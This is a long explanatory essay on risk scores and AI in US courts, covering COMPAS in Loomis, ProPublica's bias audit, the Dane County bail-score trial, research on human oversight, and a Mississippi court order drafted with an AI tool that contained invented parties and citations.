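- nobody had yet checked the tool's accuracy on a Wisconsin population;
- the developers did not intend it for sentencing.

Freeman argues that these warnings offer defendants no real protection. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by minority defendants knows to be careful, but she does not learn how large the error is likely to be, or whether it affects the score of the defendant in front of her.

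In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court turned it down over her objection.

Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* points out a paradox in the ruling. The court upheld the use of the score because Judge Horne would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use a score that is acceptable only when it changes nothing, and if it might change the sentence, the defendant's objection to its secrecy still needs an answer.

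The court also had to take Judge Horne's word that the score had made no difference. He said so at a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he may have been sincere but mistaken about what had influenced him. According to Rosenberg, the state's Court of Appeals thought he had relied on the score. Loomis's case alone could not show how much such scores sway judges, and researchers later tested this in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017.

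### Is it enough to check the inputs?

The Loomis court was right that a defendant who sees his recorded answers can catch some errors. The Kansas Court of Appeals has insisted on at least that access. Officials had assessed John Walls with a different tool. He asked to see the questions, his answers and their scores, but got only a cover page with his general scores. Brookings reports that the appeals court threw out his sentence because he could not challenge the accuracy of the information behind it.

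Checking that a defendant's answers are correct does not show whether the formula uses them properly. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used the fact that he was a man. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The state argued that it only compared men with other men, which would probably have given him a lower score than a comparison with everyone, because men reoffend more often than women. Loomis could confirm that the form recorded his sex correctly, but he could not tell whether this had raised or lowered his score.

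The court also said that Loomis could have used other facts to argue that the score was wrong. To do this well, he needed to know which facts the score already included. Suppose a defendant tells the judge that he has given up drugs. A judge who doesn't know whether COMPAS has already lowered his score for this might count it twice or give him no credit for it.

Judge Horne may himself have counted Loomis's criminal history twice. He said the score reinforced a conclusion he had drawn partly from that history. But the score is also based largely on criminal history, so it was bound to be high for a man with 12 arrests, and its agreement with the judge was only weak evidence that he was right.

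### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes a prisoner who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. At 16, Glenn Rodríguez took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. When he came before New York's parole board in July 2016, he had been in prison for about 25 years, the last ten or so without a disciplinary infraction. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and taken college classes. The board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

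The official who filled in the form had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. COMPAS takes in the disciplinary record separately, so the answer to question 19 is the official's opinion. Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't tell whether it mattered, because question 19 might have had almost no weight.

Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man had given the same answers except on question 19. Another had a "yes" on that question changed to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. This is good evidence that the question mattered, but it does not prove what Rodríguez's own score should have been. The same correction might have lowered his score less if the formula weighs an answer differently depending on the rest of the form.

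The prison could have settled the matter by correcting the answer and running the software again. In September 2016 a staff member agreed in writing that the answer should be changed, but no new assessment followed, even after Rodríguez filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he returned to the board with the same score. In an op-ed reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Wexler writes that Rodríguez could not explain how the mistake had affected his score because he did not know the software's weights. The board released him anyway, after one commissioner said that he had been only 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life.

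If the formula had been public, Rodríguez would not have had to investigate the score himself, and he could have shown the board a corrected one. But publication would not have made anyone at the prison correct the official score. The staff knew about the error by September, and the score stayed wrong because nobody acted on it.

### ProPublica's audit in Florida

ProPublica's reporters showed how much outsiders can learn about COMPAS without its formula. Using Florida's open-records law, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept those assessed before trial and used public records to find out who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk. These are its results for black and white defendants:

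| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among black defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 805 out of 1,795 as higher risk, a false-positive rate of 45 per cent. For white defendants, the rate was 23 per cent, or 349 out of 1,488. White defendants benefited more from the opposite mistake. COMPAS had rated 48 per cent of white defendants who were rearrested as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants who were rearrested. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

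The company replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, according to ProPublica's response. Of the people rated higher risk, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants were rearrested, so a high score indicated nearly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Both sides' figures come from the same table, but ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were rearrested and compared their COMPAS ratings, while the company grouped them by rating and compared how often they were rearrested.

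COMPAS had labelled 47.7 per cent of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28 per cent of black reoffenders. Freeman mistakenly gives these figures as the shares of low-risk offenders who reoffended. Among defendants labelled low risk, 29 per cent of white defendants (461 out of 1,600) and 35 per cent of black defendants (532 out of 1,522) were rearrested, so the rate was higher for black defendants, not lower as Freeman writes.

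ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), it applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The records ended in April 2016, so someone assessed in late 2014, for example, had been observed for less than two years. ProPublica left such people out unless they had been rearrested. This makes reoffending look more common than it was, and makes high scores look more accurate. It should not affect the false-positive rates much, because they are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. Outsiders could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, but they cannot check Northpointe's formula in the same way.

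### Why a score cannot satisfy both sides

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica and the company were asking for things that no realistic score could deliver together. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV (positive predictive value), the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend;
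- FPR, the false-positive rate, or the share of those who don't reoffend whom the score rated higher risk;
- FNR, the false-negative rate, or the share of those who reoffend whom the score rated low risk.

They are related by the equation

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. In group A, 50 per cent reoffend, and in group B, 40 per cent do. The score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups.

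In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the score rates 65 per cent of them, or 325, as higher risk. With a PPV of 0.6, three people rated higher risk reoffend for every two who don't, so the score also rates about 217 people who don't reoffend as higher risk. That is 217 of the 500 people in the group who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of about 43 per cent.

In group B, the score correctly rates 260 of the 400 people who reoffend as higher risk. It also gives that rating to about 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of about 29 per cent. The formula treats both groups alike by the company's definition, but people who do not reoffend are still more likely to be rated higher risk if they are in group A.

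If group A's false-positive rate were lowered to 29 per cent and the PPV kept at 0.6, the equation shows that the score would miss 57 per cent of the reoffenders in group A, compared with only 35 per cent in group B. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score produces no false positives. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal even with a much higher cutoff for high risk.

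Chouldechova's result shows that unequal error rates can arise without anyone having put race into the formula, though it does not prove that the company was right. It also shows that somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more. That choice depends on what officials do with the score. A false positive may do little harm if a high score gets someone a place on a treatment programme, but it can do serious harm if the score brings a longer sentence. Chouldechova works out the difference in punishment under a simple policy that gives everyone rated low risk one sentence and everyone else a longer one. If those sentences were one year and three years, then with ProPublica's false-positive rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would on average serve 2 × (0.45 − 0.23) years, or about five months, more than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

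Both sides also rely on arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the gap between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects policing. A high score could then predict arrest equally well for both groups and still overstate how many black defendants commit new crimes. Examining the equation or the COMPAS formula would not reveal this, because the error is in the arrest records.

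### What the audit could not tell Loomis

Like the study of American mortgage rates, ProPublica's audit found a pattern across thousands of people without access to the formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the audit's findings, which helped justify the warning about minority offenders.

But the audit could not show whether any one defendant's score was wrong. A black man in Broward County whom COMPAS rated as higher risk could learn from the table that about 37 in 100 black defendants with that rating were not rearrested, but not whether he was likely to be one of them or whether a clerk had ticked the wrong box on his form. An error like the one Rodríguez found would hardly change the county's averages, so it would not show up in the audit.

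Even waiting would not have helped Loomis, because a man in prison, like a rejected loan applicant, gets no chance to prove the forecast wrong.

### Whether the secret formula is worth having

COMPAS does not appear to predict reoffending much better than public methods, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. In January 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* in the journal Science Advances, using the Broward data. They found that people recruited online who had no expertise in criminal justice, given a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A simple statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was also about as accurate.

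In its response, equivant said that the study wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and that the researchers had not validated their results on an independent sample. The second complaint is reasonable, since a model that works in one Florida county may do worse elsewhere. The first doesn't help the company much, because if COMPAS uses only a few of the answers to predict reoffending, it is less surprising that a model with two inputs can match it, and harder to see what the secrecy protects. Publishing the list of inputs would also make outsiders less likely to miscount them. Rudin's three-rule list, which she also tested on Broward County records, likewise suggests that a simple model can match COMPAS's accuracy.

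A state that wanted to keep COMPAS could still let defendants examine it. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases.

A judge can instead issue a protective order, which lets the defence and its experts study the method but punishes them if they pass it on. Washington Monthly reports that the developer of STRmix, a program that matches DNA samples, offers defendants its source code on these terms. The developer says it has more than half of the American market, while its main rival says disclosure would ruin it. In another case, a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of its own DNA software, and the defence's experts promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to favour the prosecution.

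### Rules and proposals since the ruling

By 2016 several American states required judges to receive risk assessments at sentencing, and others allowed it. In April 2024 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, asked for advice on using AI safely in criminal justice. A group of computer scientists that included Cristopher Moore replied that systems with hidden processes should have no part in critical decisions where constitutional rights are at stake. Their recommendations do not bind any court. The group published a version of its argument in August 2025. By then the government had rescinded the executive order that prompted the request, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* (2025).

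The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban might not cover a score that rests mainly on past convictions and that a judge weighs with other evidence.

Moore compares defendants with borrowers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, who can see the data in their credit reports and dispute mistakes but can't question what the algorithm does with the data. The Wisconsin court gave Loomis much the same rights, which Moore thinks are not enough. His group also wants such systems to give a probability, such as a 7 per cent chance of rearrest for a violent felony, instead of a label like "high risk". Judge Horne would then have had to say what chance of a new offence he considered too high for probation, and Loomis could have disputed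 the number.

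## The Dane County trial of judges using a risk score

American judges also use risk scores soon after an arrest, to decide whether to release a person until trial. One of these scores, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), has a published formula, so defendants can check how it is calculated, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. They gave the score to the judge in a random half of cases and compared the results with those in the other half.

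### Calculating a score

The PSA estimates three risks: that a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a new violent crime. It uses his age, the current charge and his record, but not his race or sex. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the score from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, and its *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for each factor.

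This calculation gives the new-crime score for an invented 22-year-old. He was already awaiting trial on another charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and missed a court date last year.

| Factor | Possible points | His points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
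| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

Another published table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 7 points become a 5. If the missed court date belongs to someone else with the same name, the defendant should have 6 points and a score of 4. He can show the judge exactly how much the mistake raised his score, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with question 19. APPR, an organisation that supports courts using the PSA, says every report must show the results for all nine factors (*PSA Requirements*, 2022). It also says court staff must calculate the scores by computer, to avoid arithmetic errors.

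Published rules also let outsiders find oddities in the formula. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to use the person's age at the current arrest, even if it is a second arrest in the same case. Someone who is arrested at 22, misses a hearing and is arrested again for that at 23 gains at most one point for the missed hearing and loses two for his age. Missing the hearing can therefore lower his new-crime score, although it may raise his score for missing court dates.

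A local set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores and other information into a recommendation. In the trial this was either a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money before leaving jail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

### Who saw the score, and what changed

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. A court employee numbered the cases as they came in. Other staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes had information from the lawyers about the defendant's record, job or family, so the trial tested what the PSA adds to an ordinary hearing.

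The main research papers use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. These counts come from a preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024):

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA cash bail, judge cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
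| PSA signature bond, judge signature bond | 510 | 543 |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76 per cent when the judge had, a small but real influence. Even after seeing a recommendation for cash bail, the judge ordered a signature bond 48 per cent of the time. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

The score may matter most in borderline cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in bail. The court official called the decision close and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

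### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

A judge can err by ordering a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can observe only the first kind of mistake. Once the judge has set cash bail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, because he may be in jail, or behaving well to get his money back. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

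Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the random assignment to get around it. The judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. These people are of two sorts:

share who would stay out of trouble = share given a signature bond who did + share given cash bail unnecessarily.

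The total is the same in both groups, and researchers can count the people on signature bonds. If the PSA raises their share by one percentage point, unnecessary bail must have fallen by one point. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing how common unnecessary bail is in either group. (The journal article prints this step with a sign reversed, but the theorem that follows from it is correct.)

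In the earlier paper by Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and had no new arrest without the PSA, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) with it, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. The two kinds of mistake together fell by a little under two points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between defendants, also found no significant improvement. The trial could have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

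Their method assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which may not be strictly true. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecution and defence also received the score, and the official in the PBS Wisconsin report mentioned the score at the hearing. A defendant who learns that a formula rated him a good risk might behave differently, though the effect is probably small.

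### The judge, the score and both together

The PSA did not decide by itself in any group, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if it had. In the group without the PSA, following it would have changed 284 decisions. In 195 of these cases the judge had ordered a signature bond, so the researchers knew how the defendant behaved on one. In the other 89 the judge had set cash bail, so they did not know how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. In essence, they calculated the PSA's mistakes under the most and least favourable assumptions about the unknown cases, and used the other group to narrow the range.

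The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA, and would not have significantly reduced releases followed by a new crime. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes of any kind, the data show that the judge does better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. If the two are equally bad, the data do not show which is better. The paper's summary says that replacing the judge gives worse performance but omits this condition. For violent crime, the threshold in the preprint is only 0.35, so the case for the judge is stronger.

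Part of the PSA's disadvantage may come from its recommendation rules rather than its scores. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25 per cent. More lenient rules would have produced fewer unnecessary bail orders from the same scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA. Their rule would show the judge the PSA only for people with fairly high scores on both six-point scales and a warning for violence, and it would lower the rate of mistakes by just one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions, like the PSA's recommendations, were harsher than the judge's.

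### The final results

The full trial found somewhat larger effects on some decisions. Danser and colleagues report that among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, such as the invented 22-year-old, 58 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was unavailable and 45 per cent when it was available. Most of this 13-point difference consisted of defendants who instead had to pay $500 or less.

These changes made no measurable difference to crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. In the interim data, the PSA appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues presented this only as suggestive.

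Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that cash bail seldom works. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same on either.

The second explanation also weakens the comparison between the judge and the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit it after paying bail. In that case, a perfect forecast of the person's behaviour would not help the judge prevent the crime. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say a measure using both possible outcomes would need stronger assumptions.

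Secrecy cannot explain why the PSA failed to help, since the judge and both lawyers had the printout and anyone could look up how the points were assigned. The formula shows why a defendant scored 5, but finding out whether a 5 predicts much in Dane County, or whether bail would change what he does, requires data on outcomes. An open formula makes local tests easier, and other places have run them. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examined how well the scores predicted outcomes there, including by race and gender.

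In a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the county heard the trial's final results. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool in use that commissioners, who conduct these hearings, need not follow. Danser and colleagues found no harm from the PSA, so the county had no urgent reason to stop using it, but it also had no evidence of a benefit.

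### Kentucky and Virginia

Studies from other states also suggest that judges respond to scores without following them closely. These studies did not use random assignment, so they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect, but they cover many more judges.

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges considerably changed how they set bail, but releases before trial rose only a little. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases.

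In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright examined who benefited from a Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default, and they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The formula treated the two groups alike at this point, so an audit of the formula alone would have missed the disparity, which came from the judges' discretion.

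In Virginia, judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Their data show that one reason was judges' leniency with young defendants, who often have high scores. The judges may still have been right, because a sentence has purposes that a risk score does not measure. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act, even if the younger one is more likely to offend again.

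### Does a human decision-maker protect people?

Governments often answer worries about algorithms by promising that a person will make the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this when it let judges use COMPAS with written warnings. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

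Part of his case rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a mostly reliable computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its mistaken advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

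The opposite failure is overriding good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), compared bail judges' overrides with what an algorithm would have decided. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative events.

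Useful overrides also happen outside this minority of judges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave wrong risk scores to staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they also had the caller's report and records on the family.

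The Dane County trial partly supports human review, since the judge rejected many recommendations that would have led to unnecessary bail. But the judge avoided just as many mistakes without the PSA, and seeing its recommendations did not make the judge significantly better at telling when they were wrong. Green's remedy is for agencies to show evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human review works, and to win public approval, before they adopt it. Dane County collected such evidence but expanded the PSA before the results were in.

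Recent research suggests why some reviewers do better than others. *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*, a *Neuroscience News* summary of MIT research, reports that AI alone made decisions more effectively than people working with AI, though teams did well at creative tasks. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) stresses feedback, because people who learn the right answer after each case can find out how accurate they and the AI are, and when to trust which. Bail judges rarely get this feedback. They may hear about a released defendant who returns to court on a new charge, but they never learn which of the people they held on bail would have been harmless.

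Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to review well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI. Afterwards, that share fell to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

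Some researchers therefore propose that the person and the AI decide separately, without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The first person cannot defer to the computer and has to keep practising their own judgement. In Dane County, the judge who had not seen the PSA disagreed with it in 30 per cent of cases, so the county would have needed a second judge for the same share of hearings.

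## The Mississippi court order drafted with AI

A language model can draft a judge's order, including the reasons, for the judge to correct and sign, whereas a risk score gives the judge a number to weigh. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that one of his law clerks (lawyers who research and draft for a judge) had drafted with an AI tool. The order named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that are not in the law and cited witnesses who may not exist. Fifteen months later an appeals court took the case away from him.

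### An order with invented evidence

The case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, concerns House Bill 1193, which Mississippi passed in April 2025. The law bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and it restricts teaching about the "divisive concepts" it lists. Schools that keep breaking it can lose state money. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law was too vague and violated their freedom of speech.

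They asked Wingate for a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law for a short time until the court can hold a fuller hearing. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win and that they would otherwise suffer harm the court could not repair later. The court also weighs that harm against the harm to the other side and the public interest. Wingate granted the order on 20 July. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, list what was wrong with it:

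| What the order contained | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, such as the Mississippi Library Association | The complaint |
| Two officials named as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles | The complaint |
| Four phrases quoted from the law, such as "critical race theory", that are not in it | The text of the law |
| Declarations (sworn written statements) by four people who had filed none | The case record |
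| Three universities that had supposedly cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | The complaint and the evidence |
| A 1974 appeals court ruling, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist | The law reports |

The invented details were plausible enough that someone skimming the draft would have had little reason to question them. A library association might well have joined such a lawsuit. Two of the false quotations, "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating", are terms from a 2020 presidential order on diversity training, so a language model could easily have associated them with a law like this one.

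### The lawyers object

Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (2025). The state attorney general's office compared the order with the complaint, the law and the record, and on 22 July it asked Wingate to clarify or correct it. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request. The lawyers could spot the errors without knowing that anyone had used AI, because they had written or read every document that the order misdescribed. The state also had a motive to check the order because it had lost.

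On 23 July Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and removed the original from the public docket, the court's list of filings in a case. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the new version was stamped 20 July although he had signed it on 22 July. The attorney general's office could then only ask him to restore the original alongside the new version and explain what had happened. It pointed out that the press had already quoted the false passages, which nobody could now look up on the docket.

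Wingate refused on 1 August, writing that "No further explanation is warranted," according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge correct clerical mistakes and oversights without reopening the decision.

Wingate's later letter about the affair twice gives the case number as 21-cv-417 instead of 25-cv-417, a clerical mistake that anyone could correct without rethinking anything. Deleting four witnesses from a court order is different, because a reader needs to know what the judge concluded from their statements and whether the remaining evidence is enough.

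He hid the original because people might cite it in future cases. A notice at the top of the document would have prevented that. According to Arrington, the appeals court later called itself "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy to another motion, although Wingate says the clerk's office also kept one.

### A senator gets an explanation

Vance and Bose (2025) quoted the law professor Christina Frohock in *AI ruling?*, a report for the news site Mississippi Today. She said that lawyers can't demand an explanation from a judge who makes such mistakes, although a judge can demand one from a lawyer. She thought the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeals court insisted.

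On 6 October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Wingate to ask whether AI had played a part in the order. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the federal courts but can't overturn a ruling. In a reply dated 21 October, Wingate (2025) said that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes answers, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said that someone had then posted this early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks, and he blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

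Robinson notes that the appeals court relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose. The letter includes neither the clerk's prompts nor Perplexity's answers, so outsiders cannot tell which errors came from the software, or whether some of the legal reasoning did too. His account that a draft was posted too early explains the original order, but not why the corrected order, which he signed after the lawyers had warned him, still cited *Cousins*.

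### The false case that stayed in

Vance and Bose tried to look up *Cousins* in July 2025 and could not find it. They reported this on July 28, and within two days The Volokh Conspiracy repeated it with the full citation, including the volume and page. Anyone with access to a law library could have confirmed their finding in a few minutes.

The people with the power to correct the order, unlike the journalists, left the citation in place. On 18 August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the final judgment. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, including its citation of *Cousins*. In his October letter, Wingate promised that his staff would in future print out every case he cited, but he did not mention the false citation.

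Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. On 21 August 2026 the court told the lawyers to prepare to discuss whether the case should go to another judge, "especially in light of the use of AI", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. The false citation came up at the hearing on 31 August. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the court's opinion, in which the court wrote that "it was discovered" there, although the press had reported it 13 months earlier.

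### Did the errors affect the decision?

In his letter, Wingate defended the word "clerical", saying he had meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information, not that there were errors in "core legal reasoning" or in the outcome. Rob McDuff, who represented the plaintiffs, told the appeals court that the use of AI was serious, but that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

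This defence has some merit. Whether a law is too vague depends mainly on its wording, so the plaintiffs could argue vagueness without the four missing witnesses. Wingate also reached the same conclusion in August, after a further hearing and without most of the invented material.

However, some of that material was directly relevant to what the plaintiffs had to show. The cancelled programmes would have been evidence that the law was already doing harm, and the false quotations would have helped to show that it targeted particular ideas. To establish that none of this mattered, Wingate would have had to explain why the plaintiffs still met the requirements on the genuine evidence alone, but he only removed the false passages. At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the inventions "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning", according to Legal Tech Monitor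 (2026).

Reaching the same result twice doesn't settle the question either, because the genuine evidence may have been sufficient, or Wingate may have made up his mind in July and been reluctant to change it. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted Judge Horne's word that the risk score had made no difference to the sentence, but the Fifth Circuit was unwilling to trust Wingate in the same way.

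On 22 October 2026 the court threw out the injunction and ordered the case reassigned. It has two tests for reassignment and found that Wingate's case met both. Under the first, it considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views that rest on mistaken findings, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether that benefit would justify the repeated work. According to passages of the opinion in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court thought that after such an embarrassment Wingate would be tempted to prove he had been right all along, and that sending the case back to him would lower public esteem for the courts. Under the second test, the court considers how the case would look to an objective observer, who, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), "might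 question the impartiality of the proceedings".

Neither test required the appeals court to find out what had led Wingate to block the law. The court could not tell who had produced the legal analysis it objected to, and blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". Nobody could establish the real reasons for the decision. Reassigning the case was a way to deal with this, since a new judge would have to give new reasons.

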